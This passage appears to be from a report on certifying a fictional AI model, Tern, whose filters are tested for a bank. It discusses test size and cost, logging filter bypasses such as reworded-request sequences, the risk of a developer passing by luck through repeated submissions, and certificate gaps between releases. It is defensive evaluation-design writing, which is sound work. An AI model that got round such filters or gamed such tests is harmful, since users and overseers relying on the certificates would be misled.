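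If someone posts a way past Tern's filters that the certificate excludes, such as a sequence of reworded requests, the evaluator should add it to the log beside the certificate, where the bank's software can find it.

### Keeping up with releases

The sample certificate lapses after any change to the files it covers, and the evaluation behind it took 20 business days. If Ardley adjusted a filter every week, customers would be using a new version before the evaluator finished testing the old one. The rules in the table prevent this problem only if the automated test is quick and accurate.

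The 1,000-request test is not accurate enough to repeat so often, since even a version of Tern well within the limit could easily fail it. A 10,000-request test would be much more accurate. At the prototype's prices and 300 tokens per reply, it would cost about $174 and take 19 machines one day, although testing a large model would cost much more. A program would have to grade most of the replies, with people checking a sample. Running the test in a TEE would also keep the requests secret from Ardley, so the evaluator could reuse them.

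Frequent testing also gives Ardley more chances to pass by luck. If it submitted 20 versions that each failed 1 per cent of requests, the chance that at least one passed the 1,000-request test would be about 44 per cent. The log should therefore include every attempt, and the evaluator should require a larger test after repeated failures.

Skilled people attacking a new model cannot work this fast. If Ardley released a new model every ten weeks and each evaluation took four weeks from the release date, the current model would have a certificate for at most six of every ten weeks. Ardley could close the gap by giving the evaluator the final version four weeks before release, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept that delay voluntarily.

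A cheaper solution is for Ardley to keep the last certified version running until the evaluator finishes reviewing the new one. The bank could stay on the older version for those four weeks, and customers who cared more about new abilities could switch at once. If someone found a serious flaw in the older version in the meantime, Ardley would have to repair it under the same rules.
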